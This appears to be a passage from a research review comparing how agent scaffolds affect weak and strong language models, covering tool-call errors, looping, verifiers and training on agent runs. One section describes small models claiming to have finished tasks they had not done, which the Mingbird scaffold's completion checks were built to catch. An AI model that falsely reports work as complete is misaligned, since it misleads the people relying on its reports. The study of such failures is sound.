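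The model was not weak at this task, since its normal answers were wrong only about once in 1,000. Its errors were also close to independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on 10,000 random moves, it never failed at the same move both times. To keep errors independent, MAKER discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Without this rule, the first two votes were both wrong on noticeably more moves. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

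The puzzle also suited the method. Meyerson and colleagues knew the steps in advance and put the strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Each position fits in a short prompt, and the right move is unique, so software can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test reliable execution, not problem-solving.

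A strong model in MAKER could at best have matched this result, so its only possible advantage would have been lower cost. The small model's gain came partly from work the designers had done for it. On a job like fixing auth.ts, nobody can list the steps beforehand, because each depends on what the last one revealed, and several different edits may be right. Putting more steps in each call is expensive too, because the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula. The team has begun letting models divide up the task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

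## Why do weaker models fail inside some scaffolds?

Weaker models tend to make more invalid tool calls, miss more requirements and repeat failed actions more often. These failures support the claim that weak models can't make full use of a scaffold. But some of their worst results come from scaffolds that require an unfamiliar format or have faults that also affect strong models. The same weak model may do much better in another scaffold.

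### Two bad scaffolds for weak models

*Harness-Bench* ran ten models in seven scaffolds, once on each of 274 general work tasks. Tasks give partial credit, but a forbidden action, such as disclosing private data, reduces the score to zero. For nine models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a difference of 39.2 points.

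Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). However, each model's average and variation come from the same seven scores, so a very low score on one scaffold lowers the average and raises the variation. Two scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot, account for most of the pattern.

| Model | Range in the other five scaffolds | Goose | Nanobot |
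|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.8–73.1 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0–69.5 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3–65.1 | 25.9 | 34.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.8–59.6 | 52.7 | 52.2 |

Without those two scaffolds, the rank correlation in the published scores is only −0.15. In the other five, Gemma is the weakest of the ten models, and its scores also vary the least.

A model's sensitivity to scaffolds doesn't show whether they helped it. Nearly all of Gemma's variation comes from scoring 6 or 7 points lower in two scaffolds, but its sensitivity would have been the same if those two had raised its score by the same amount. *Harness-Bench* also has no minimal scaffold as a baseline, so it can't show which of its seven scaffolds helped a model and which held it back.

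Even for strong models, the scaffold affected how often they completed a task in full. GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, although its average scores in the two differed by less than 2 points. Across the ten models, those with higher average scores did not show less variation across scaffolds in how often they earned full credit (the correlation was +0.16).

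### How Qwen failed in Goose

OpenCode has a tool called `read` for opening text files. Goose instead has a shell and an image reader, so a model has to open text files with a shell command. *Harness-Bench* found 69 calls to nonexistent tools in 261 of Qwen's runs in Goose, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. The same number of runs in OpenCode had none. A separate count found 273 attempts to open text files with Goose's image reader.

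In one task, Qwen had to recover a set of calibration certificates. In Goose, it called the image reader with an incomplete filename and got an error. By its tenth request, it had identified both the tool and the filename as wrong, but its next calls repeated both mistakes. The run produced 17 tool errors. Qwen eventually read the file it needed and queried the database, but it never wrote the recovery plan, and it scored zero with six required files missing at the end. In OpenCode, it read the file at request 3, wrote the plan at request 8, then applied and checked it, and scored 0.92 out of 1.

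Qwen also left work unfinished. In a data-management task, it worked out the main restrictions but then kept discussing details such as reference syntax and never wrote a plan. In another task, it began a call to write a file but never completed it. The unfinished call resembles the cut-off outputs that Liu and Han found with the same model in OpenCode, although *Harness-Bench* set the output limit to each model's maximum. *Harness-Bench* doesn't establish what ended each run. Qwen's median run in Goose made only 5 requests to the model, compared with 15 in OpenCode.

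The team picked these cases because Qwen scored zero in Goose and at least 0.80 in OpenCode, so they can't show how common such failures are. In a broader sample of 80 Goose runs, Qwen made 41 tool errors and recovered from 40. Of those errors, 35 involved the wrong type of tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 28 errors of that type in its own sample but scored only 3 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode over all the tasks. Gemma made no such errors. So choosing the wrong tool didn't depend closely on ability, and it didn't have to ruin a run. Qwen's larger problem was often failing to resume the work afterwards.

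Nor was Qwen unable to use Goose at all. On 26 tasks involving images, it scored 50.9 in Goose and 45.9 in OpenCode.

### Ability, design or mismatch?

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) sorts agent failures by the capability involved, such as tool use, instruction following or planning. Qwen's calls to `read` count as tool-use failures, even though a tool with that name would have prevented them, so the category doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold was responsible.

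Changing only the model or only the scaffold gives better evidence of why a weaker model fails. If the model stops failing when it gets a different interface, the likely cause is a mismatch between the model and the original interface. If strong models have the same trouble in the same scaffold, the scaffold is probably badly designed. Limited ability is the better explanation when weaker models fail more often across many scaffolds.

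A small model's failure is hard to interpret unless a larger model is tested too. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, itayinbarr reports that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model tried to overwrite an existing file in about 57% of programming exercises, which could destroy working code. The test included no larger model, so it doesn't show that the model's size caused this behavior.

### Malformed and missing tool calls

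*MENTOR* (2025), a paper on training small models to use tools, reports that 31.6% of a small model's tool calls were invalid, compared with 1.7% for its large teacher model. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) examined 200 failures of small models, including Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. About 32% of the failures were malformed calls, such as those with a wrong tool name or a missing parameter. In the other main pattern, the model answered in ordinary language without calling a tool, which ends a basic agent loop.

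Weaker models' errors inside some scaffolds partly reflect ability, but the required format can matter more than model size. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested four small models in five scaffolds on 18 tasks, with thinking turned off, and scored only the files each run left behind. One of the scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, requires every reply to include a shell command in a marked block, and ends the run if the model keeps breaking this rule.

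| Model | Runs with repeated format errors in mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.75B | 15 of 18 |
| Qwen3.5, 1.9B | 15 of 18 |
| Granite 4.2, 3.7B | 0 of 18 |
| Qwen3.5, 4.7B | 16 of 18 |

The largest Qwen model had as much trouble as the smallest, while Granite had none. The same 4.7B Qwen model averaged 0.15 in mini-SWE-agent but 0.89 in pi, another small scaffold, which accepts structured tool calls, so its failures in mini-SWE-agent were mostly due to the reply format. A minimal scaffold can therefore be a poor baseline. A study that used mini-SWE-agent as the baseline for this model would measure a gain of 0.74 from pi, mostly because of the format difference.

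Strong models also have trouble using tools. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks that involve many applications, found that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors, and that this correlation was strongest for GPT-5.

### Missed requirements and long prompts

One *Harness-Bench* task required the model to judge cases against a policy and cite every clause that applied, including an exception for a missing receipt. The main decisions were right in 64 of the 70 combinations of model and scaffold, but 21 of those runs left out the exception.

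GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 included it in all seven scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash included it in only one of seven, and Gemma in none of the five where its main decisions were right. These differences between models persist across scaffolds, so they look like differences in ability, but the evidence comes from a single clause in a single task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also included it in only three of seven scaffolds, although its average benchmark score was almost as high as Luna's.

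The model had to follow this requirement because it was part of the task. A model might more easily miss an instruction in a scaffold's long system prompt, but there is less evidence on that. On Liu and Han's larger set of bug fixes, the two Qwen models scored less than 2 points lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, even though Claude Code's prompt is much longer. This suggests that a long prompt alone does little harm to models with 27 or 35 billion parameters, but it could still harm a 2-billion-parameter model more.

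### Losing track over many turns

A model can also lose track of what it has already done. In *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark of planning with tools, the most common invalid call across the models tested was one whose inputs didn't exist yet. For example, a model might request the second step of a location search before completing the first, even though the prompt gave the order. This error isn't limited to weak models, but Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept an accurate running total for more turns, which suggests that ability affects how soon a model loses track.

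The scaffold can cause the same problem by removing information. *Harness-Bench* inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced tool results the model hadn't yet seen with a notice that they had been shortened. In one programming task, Nanobot kept much of the model's old reasoning but removed recent tool results. The model repeatedly reread small parts of the source code and didn't start writing its fix until request 46. The run took 67 requests, compared with 12 in Codex.

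Nanobot has a design fault that affected strong models as well. Problems with saved state or output files appeared in 26% of GPT-5.6 Sol's sampled runs in Nanobot and 29% of Qwen's, compared with 3% to 5% of runs in the other six scaffolds. A language model labeled the errors, and two human reviewers agreed with its labels on at least 97 of the 100 runs they checked.

Qwen's score fell far more than Sol's, however. Compared with their averages in the five scaffolds other than Goose, Sol scored about 5 points lower in Nanobot and Qwen about 28 points lower. Sol may have made up for some of the lost information by doing more work, since it averaged 38 requests per task in Nanobot and at most 15 in any other scaffold. If so, the size of the drop depended partly on the model's ability to work around the scaffold's fault.

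### Small context windows

A small model on a laptop has less room for the task in an elaborate scaffold than a large model with a 200,000-token context window. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, which would fill half of the 32,768-token window that Wang and Huang used on a consumer graphics card. OpenCode's would fill about a fifth of that window, and mini-SWE-agent's about 2%.

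The small context window is a hardware limit, though, and would also hurt a strong model. In Fan and colleagues' test with a similarly sized window, Nemotron-3 550B did no better than the 30B model until context management was turned on.

Long tool lists may cause failures even when they fit in the context window. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds that failure rates generally rise with the size and variety of the tool set. A longer list takes up more space and also makes it harder to choose the right tool. The review doesn't separate these two effects or compare them by model size.

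Tool results can fill a context window much faster than tool descriptions do. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for one database record and the agent retrieved ten thousand. The scaffold added all of them to the prompt, and the next request crashed.

What happens after a prompt grows too large depends on the scaffold. On one image task in *Harness-Bench*, the same Qwen model's prompt grew too large in both Nanobot and Goose. Nanobot retried with a request of nearly the same size, which failed again. Goose requested a summary and resumed with about 8,400 tokens, down from 64,000 in the last successful request.

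### Repeated calls

A repeated mistake can fill the context window by itself. Wang and Huang describe a run in pi with the 0.75B Qwen model. Pi has no tool for listing a folder, so the model tried to use the shell, but it left out the quotation marks the path needed. The shell returned the error "cd: too many arguments". The model issued a listing command 274 times, 273 of them identical. Each turn added 113 tokens until the window was full, and the run ended without any of the required files.

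*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) offers an explanation for such loops. Scaffolds normally keep a failed call and its error message in the conversation so that the model can learn from the mistake. Gumaan measured how likely six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

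To find out why models repeat failed calls, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. For the smallest model, seeing the call followed by this acknowledgement raised the log-probability of repeating it by 21.7, and the real error message raised it by another 2.2. Across all the tests, the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying the earlier call, much as Sinha and colleagues' models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones.

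Larger models within a family copied the failed call less often. When each model always chose its most likely next word, SmolLM2 repeated the call exactly in 43% of cases with 135 million parameters, 41% with 360 million and 27% with 1.7 billion. Copying also varied by family, and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1.2 billion never repeated the call exactly. Gumaan blames the scaffold, because keeping the exact text of the call causes most of the harm. But if larger models copy less, the same scaffold harms weaker models more, so ability matters too. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, and created the failed calls by altering correct ones instead of using the models' own mistakes.

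### Stopping with nothing done

In Wang and Huang's study, 127 of the 357 usable runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended as if nothing had gone wrong. The smallest model had 48 of these empty runs out of 88, and the largest, at 4.7B parameters, had 16 out of 90. Thirteen of those 16 were in mini-SWE-agent, mostly because of its reply format. In the other four scaffolds, the largest model had only 3 empty runs out of 72.

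The decline with size suggests that ability matters, but the scaffold matters too. Across all four models, the share of empty runs ranged from 6% in Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built themselves, to 69% in mini-SWE-agent. Some of these runs timed out and others got stuck in loops, so the totals don't measure early stopping alone.

Most scaffolds let the model decide when it has finished, which works well only if the model rarely stops before the job is done. In Fan and colleagues' test, Nemotron-3 30B often stopped before editing a file unless it had a to-do list.

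## Can a scaffold and a weak model be fitted to each other?

Either can be fitted to the other, but so far the fit has usually been narrow. Scaffolds written for a particular weak model and kind of task have produced some very large gains, often because the scaffold does work the model would otherwise have to do. Training a small model on records of agent runs also raises its scores, but part of the improvement tends to disappear when the model is used with another scaffold.

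### Strong models that write scaffolds for a weaker one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and, in some runs, for Gemini-3.5-flash. The tasks came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A question might describe an object that moves while someone is out of the room and ask where that person will look for it. Each model that wrote a scaffold received 195 questions with their answers, tried its scaffold on them, and submitted a program for the full test of 3,900 questions.

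With a plain prompt and no scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 over the four tests. All 57 scaffolds for it did better. They averaged 0.763, and the best reached 0.912, a gain of 0.423. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold. Even the scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself averaged 0.681.

The low starting score accounts for some of this. On two of the four tests, each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would average 0.50. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.503 and 0.412 on them. A model that does no better than chance may well be misreading the question, for example by confusing "most likely" with "least likely". Scaffolds with rules for such wording averaged 0.09 higher than those without.

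All 57 scaffolds forced the answer into the required format, and 54 of them worked out which test a question came from and handled each test differently. In 31, the builder also wrote code that solved some questions without calling the model. In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In one run with a scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7, they answered nearly all of them. That run scored 0.879 and would have scored about the same with any model inside the scaffold.

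Much of the gain therefore came from expertise the builder had put into code, not from better reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini. That is fine for someone with thousands of these questions to answer, but the scaffold would not help with the failing tests in auth.ts.

The gain stopped at questions the builders couldn't reduce to rules. Among the eight strongest scaffolds, accuracy was 99.9% on plain questions about where an object was, but 70.0% on questions with four levels of nested belief (what one person thinks another thinks, and so on). Inferring a person's goal from their actions was also difficult. UserHarness, a scaffold people designed for such problems, still did better overall, at 0.939.

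Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini-3.5-flash, three for each model. The table shows the average scores without and with a scaffold.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.92 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.57 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.41 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.47 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.96 |

GPT-5.4-mini gained more on average, but Gemini gained slightly more on BigToM, the only test where the two models started level. On the other three tests, Gemini had much less room to improve, and the scaffolds made it slightly worse on two of them. These results show that scaffolds help most where a model is doing badly, but not that they help weaker models more at a given starting score.

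### Scaffolds for models that run on one computer

Wang and Huang designed *Mingbird* to keep small models from stopping before the work is done. When the model claims to have finished, the scaffold runs checks on the files in the working folder and rejects the claim if they fail. They compared it with three other open scaffolds on 18 tasks, using each of four models, which had 2, 4, 12 and 35 billion parameters. Mingbird averaged 0.886 and the others 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405.

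The 2B model, from Google's Gemma family, scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the strongest of the three other scaffolds. In those three, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least ninety.

The averages imply that the smallest model gained the most. The other three models must have averaged about 0.91 in Mingbird and at least 0.75 in the second-best scaffold, so they gained at most 0.16 on average, compared with 0.55 for the 2B model. The 2B model also gained more in log-odds and recovered a larger share of its missing points (75% against at most 63%).

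The comparison probably overstates Mingbird's advantage. Its designers wrote the tasks and the scoring, and ran everything on Windows, while the other scaffolds suit large cloud models and Unix-like systems. But the same disadvantage applied to the 12B and 35B models, so it doesn't obviously explain why the smallest model gained most.

A separate experiment tested the completion checks on 18 tasks that weren't used to design Mingbird. Switching off five of the six checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246), and putting the same instruction in the prompt didn't close the gap. Evidently, a small model may not check its work when told to, and software that prevents it from stopping is more reliable. In a set of probe tasks, two other parts of Mingbird changed how the model worked without a detectable effect on its score, and a third removed information that it should have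 protected.

A single developer, itayinbarr, ran a similar experiment on coding exercises. The developer's scaffold, little-coder, blocks the model from overwriting existing files, cuts off its reasoning after 2,048 tokens, repairs malformed tool calls and adds short notes on the tools that seem relevant. On the 225 exercises of the Aider Polyglot benchmark, a 9B Qwen model averaged 45.6% over two runs in little-coder and scored 19.1% in one run of Aider, an established coding tool. In one comparison, the model solved 69 exercises only in little-coder and 11 only in Aider.

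Nobody knows how much of this gain comes from fitting the scaffold to a small model, because itayinbarr tested no other model and didn't switch off individual parts of the scaffold. Aider calls the model twice per exercise, while little-coder allows up to 20 turns, and a large model might also gain from the extra turns. The result is encouraging for people who want to run models on laptops, but someone else needs to replicate it.

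### A doubling that reached 8.9%

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across nine simulated apps. The scaffold calls the same model in three roles. One call acts, one summarizes the history while preserving details such as login tokens, and one corrects proposed code. The corrector doesn't see the history, which should keep it from repeating earlier mistakes.

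The score rose from 5.4% to 8.9% at full precision, and from 3.0% to 5.9% with a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. McClendon and colleagues describe this as roughly double. The number of tasks solved, out of 168, rose from 9 to 15 at full precision and from 5 to 10 with the compressed version, and the confidence intervals overlap. At full precision, all six extra successes were in the easiest of three groups of tasks. The model solved nothing in the other two groups with or without the scaffold. GPT-4o scored 48.8% in the benchmark's original evaluation.

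In the compressed version, the corrector did reduce failures caused by calling an app with the wrong parameters, from 29 to 15 by GPT-4o's classification. Planning failures rose from 43 to 54, probably because the model got far enough to fail at planning. On the hardest tasks, hiding the history backfired because the corrector sometimes invented login tokens it couldn't see.

A different setup may help the model more than this scaffold does. McClendon and colleagues cite another team's baseline for the same model on AppWorld, which averaged 15.0% over four attempts, nearly 10 points above their own baseline. They attribute the difference to the testing protocol, but averaging over attempts doesn't raise a model's expected score, so the other team's settings must have suited the model better. The difference is larger than any gain from the three roles.

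### Sampling until something passes

Even a model that usually fails may succeed occasionally, and a scaffold can exploit this by running it many times and keeping an output that passes a verifier. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues studied this approach in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

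1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model with a 5% success rate would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. That is a far larger gain than most other kinds of scaffold could give it.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repeated attempts help less in practice. The 8B model that averaged 15.0% on AppWorld succeeded in at least one of four attempts on 32.9% of tasks. If every task had had the same 15% chance of success, the figure would have been 48%. Still, a perfect verifier would have more than doubled the model's score without changing the model.

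Stroebl and colleagues objected in 2024 that verifiers also pass wrong answers, and that these false passes cap what a weak model can reach. Suppose that a verifier accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones, and that the scaffold stops at the first answer to pass. However many attempts it allows, the chance that the accepted answer is right can't exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

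| Wrong answers that pass | Limit for a model right 5% of the time | Limit for a model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 20% | 21% | 83% |

False passes hurt the weak model's results more because it produces 19 wrong answers for every right one. To match a single attempt by the stronger model, it needs a verifier that passes no more than about 5% of wrong answers. Good unit tests may meet that standard, but a weak model's own tests probably won't, since even GPT-4's own tests let wrong solutions through.

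Later work has gained from imperfect verifiers, though much less than the formula for a perfect one would suggest. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on records of earlier runs to rank several attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing the top-ranked attempt raised their 35B agent's score from 69.7% to 73.0%. A smaller agent of theirs, for personal-assistant tasks, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 59.6% of tasks but all three times on only 31.7%, so a verifier that reliably recognized the good attempts would help a lot there.

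MAKER avoided the problem by voting on single moves, which most office or coding work doesn't allow.

### Does a fitted scaffold suit other models?

Putting a different model into a finished scaffold helps show whether the scaffold's gain comes from expertise about the task or from fit to the original model. If the gain carries over, the scaffold probably contains knowledge that any model can use.

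*HarnessNet* (2026) describes a scaffold developed automatically around a 9B Qwen model on the text game ALFWorld. Without the scaffold, that model, a fine-tuned relative of it and a small Gemma model all failed most of the games. The scaffold worked about as well with the other two models as with the original, so the improvement had little to do with behavior particular to the original model.

A scaffold optimized with a strong model can also help a weaker one. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a scaffold optimized with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6% on GAIA2, a test of general-assistant tasks. Scaffolds from two other automatic methods raised Haiku's score by less than 2 points. In *ExpHarness* (2026), scaffolds carried over from a large model to a small one did worse than scaffolds trained for the small model, so some of the benefit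 depends on fitting the scaffold to the model.

The benefit can also differ greatly between models. *Harness^2* (2026) tested three other models in a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On coding tasks, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 0.3. Gemini 3.7 Flash is the most closely related to the original model, so similarity to that model doesn't explain the gains. GLM-5 may have had more correctable failures in its usual scaffold.

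None of these scaffolds raises a model's general ability. A team that moves to a new kind of task has to find new expertise, usually from a strong model or a person.

### Training a model on agent runs

Developers can also change the model to suit the scaffold. In the most common method, a capable model attempts many tasks inside the scaffold, and the developers keep the runs that succeed. They then train the smaller model to produce the same output at each step, given everything the capable model had seen by then. Yao and colleagues used this method to get small models to run the ReAct loop. Peng and colleagues trained their coding agent on 107,000 runs by two larger models, and also used the useful parts of failed runs.

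In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) examined what happens when such models change scaffolds. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each of four trained models solved, and the same figure for the two models their developers started from.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
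| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on runs in OpenHands. Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, a drop that Thangarajah and colleagues call a collapse. The table shows two larger drops. Nex-N1 lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent, although its training had covered many formats, and SWE-Lego lost 44 in OpenCode, which couldn't parse the format of its tool calls.

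The trained models nevertheless beat their untrained versions in 15 of the 16 comparisons, the exception being SWE-Lego's formatting failure. In mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Lego gained 30 points over its untrained version, more than the 24 it gained in OpenHands. So training in one scaffold usually helped in the others too, though often by less.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the divergence to training because the untrained models' scores varied by fewer points. But those scores were low, so they had less room to drop. In log-odds, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 1.5 for untrained Qwen3-32B, 1.2 for SERA and 1.7 for Nex-N1. Only SWE-Lego's gap, at 2.5, was much larger. The OpenHands scores of all four trained models also come from published reports, whereas Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three scaffolds themselves. Differences in test conditions could account for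 part of each drop.

They suspect that the models had learned one scaffold's way of planning. Asking two of the models to write a plan before starting raised their scores by about 2 points in Claude Code and OpenCode, a small part of the losses.

*CoTrace* (2026), which improved a model and a scaffold together, gives cleaner evidence that a model can depend on its own scaffold. One version of the model, trained on recorded runs, solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in its own scaffold, and the number of runs that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64. The model was identical in both tests, so the difference came from the scaffold alone.

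How a model is trained affects how well its gains carry over to other scaffolds. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compared a 30B model trained to copy recorded runs with one trained in simulated environments. In an unfamiliar scaffold, the model that copied runs produced a valid submission in 17.7% of cases, and the other model did so in 83.9%. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a 4B model across several related scaffolds. The model still outperformed other versions of it in two new scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scored lower in both than in the one it was trained to use.

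Testing a model outside any scaffold shows whether it has become better at the underlying work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models trained for use in SWE-agent, on writing a missing method in the Django codebase. Both trained models beat the untrained one inside the scaffold, but the 32B version did not beat it outside. Its training had apparently taught it to work in the scaffold without making it better at writing the code.

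The scaffold also had opposite effects on the two model sizes. With ten steps, the 7B model scored 24.5 in the scaffold and 5.9 without it, while the 32B model scored 39.6 in the scaffold and 66.6 without it. Much of the 32B model's loss came from the step limit, since it reached 63.5 with 75 steps. Training may have left the 7B model dependent on the scaffold, which would make its gain look larger than it was.

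### Do models do best in their own developer's scaffold?

If companies train their models in their own scaffolds, the models should perform better in those scaffolds than in others. Li and colleagues tested this with 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. On three benchmarks, they compared Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, with the same models in four other scaffolds.

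Models scored highest with their own company's scaffold in two of the six comparisons. Both were with Claude Code, which led by 3.5 points on general terminal tasks and 1.1 points on professional work. GPT never scored highest with Codex.

However, coming first among five scaffolds is a demanding test, especially when only one run per task is counted. In one-on-one comparisons with the other scaffolds, Claude Code won 11 of 12 and Codex won 6 of 12. This suggests an advantage for Claude Code and none for Codex.

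Both of those models are very strong, but the study also tested a weaker one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in its own company's scaffold. On two of the three benchmarks, the model scored lower in DeepSeek's scaffold than in any other. On the third, it scored highest in DeepSeek's scaffold, completing 6 of 63 tasks compared with 5 in the next best scaffold. It's unclear whether DeepSeek had trained the model in its own scaffold.

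The best fit in the study was between a model and scaffold from different developers. Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. In OpenHands, it often requested a file edit without including the new text, and the scaffold ended 48 of Kimi's runs after repeated failures of this kind. Kimi avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, and changing a scaffold's tools costs much less than retraining a model.

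Training may help most where the scaffold is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues cite *Polar* (2026), which trained a Qwen model in several scaffolds. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, and 22.6 in Codex. Perhaps its developer had already trained it to use Qwen Code, leaving little to gain there.

### What can a model absorb from its scaffold?

Training might go further and make the scaffold unnecessary. A model could learn from the complete record of a scaffold's work and then do all of it alone. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) argue that a small model often can't do this, even with ideal training.

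The experiments began with tiny models on puzzles such as Sokoban, where a player pushes a box onto a target. A scaffold searched for solutions by calling the model repeatedly and backing out of unpromising moves. A second model, the student, then trained on records of those searches and had to solve puzzles in one continuous output. Students the same size as the original model never matched its performance with the scaffold, whatever the amount of data or length of training, but sufficiently large students did.

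Their theoretical explanation uses a map of one-way roads. Suppose a model can only determine whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A scaffold can use it to find out whether any route leads from *s* to *t*. The scaffold lists the towns it has reached, uses the model to check for a direct road from each one to every other town, and adds any new towns it finds. With *N* towns, this takes at most *N*² checks. The model's task is trivial because the scaffold keeps track of the search.

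A student without the scaffold has to answer from the whole map. Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every map if two conditions hold:

- Its written reasoning grows no faster than the logarithm of the map's size.
- NL ⊄ TC⁰.

TC⁰ is roughly the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Standard models of this kind can't solve problems outside it with so little written reasoning. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL. Most theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

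The proof covers the worst case, and a model can avoid the limitation by writing more. In an arithmetic experiment with 20 steps, models that had learned to write only the first few did far worse alone than with a scaffold, while those that wrote 19 or 20 did as well alone. Current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering, so the theorem doesn't show that they need a scaffold. The theorem also doesn't apply to a trained agent that still runs inside its loop, as all the coding models in *DCAS* did.

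The same gap appeared with a real language model on competition math. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems alone. It solved 43.6% in a scaffold that collected 64 attempts and merged them in groups of four until one solution remained, which took 85 calls per problem. A student model of the same size, trained on records of such runs, leveled off near 36%, less than half of the scaffold's improvement. Adjusting more of the student's parameters during training hardly helped.

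Starting from a 4B model closed the gap. Gai and colleagues take this as further evidence that absorbing a scaffold requires a larger model, but a 4B model probably solves more of these problems to begin with. The comparison doesn't separate what the model absorbed from what it could already do.

They also tried the merging scaffold on QED-Nano, a 4B model trained intensively on mathematical proofs. They found no clear gain with up to seven calls per problem. A clear gain appeared only with a tree of 40 calls, and the full record of that tree was too long to train a student on.

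## What does this imply for how far AI capability spreads?

Publishing a scaffold can give more people access to a capability and still leave them further behind the frontier. Scaffold code is easy to copy. Anyone can download mini-SWE-agent, and even Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. But few organizations can train a frontier model, so how much everyone else gains from a new scaffold depends on how much it helps weaker models.

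### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of progress that are easy to confuse. They studied the falling cost of training models, not scaffolds. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment *i* in computing power, or compute, as

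*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *f* improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. This has an access effect, because the same performance costs less, and a performance effect, because the same money buys better performance. The biggest spenders get the performance effect too. They can therefore stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

A leader's advantage shrinks as performance nears a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader there has almost nothing left to gain and others can catch up.

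In the basic version of this model, everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements. Scaffolds complicate this because anyone can copy the code, but a weak AI model may be unable to use it.

### Cheap improvements, open to many

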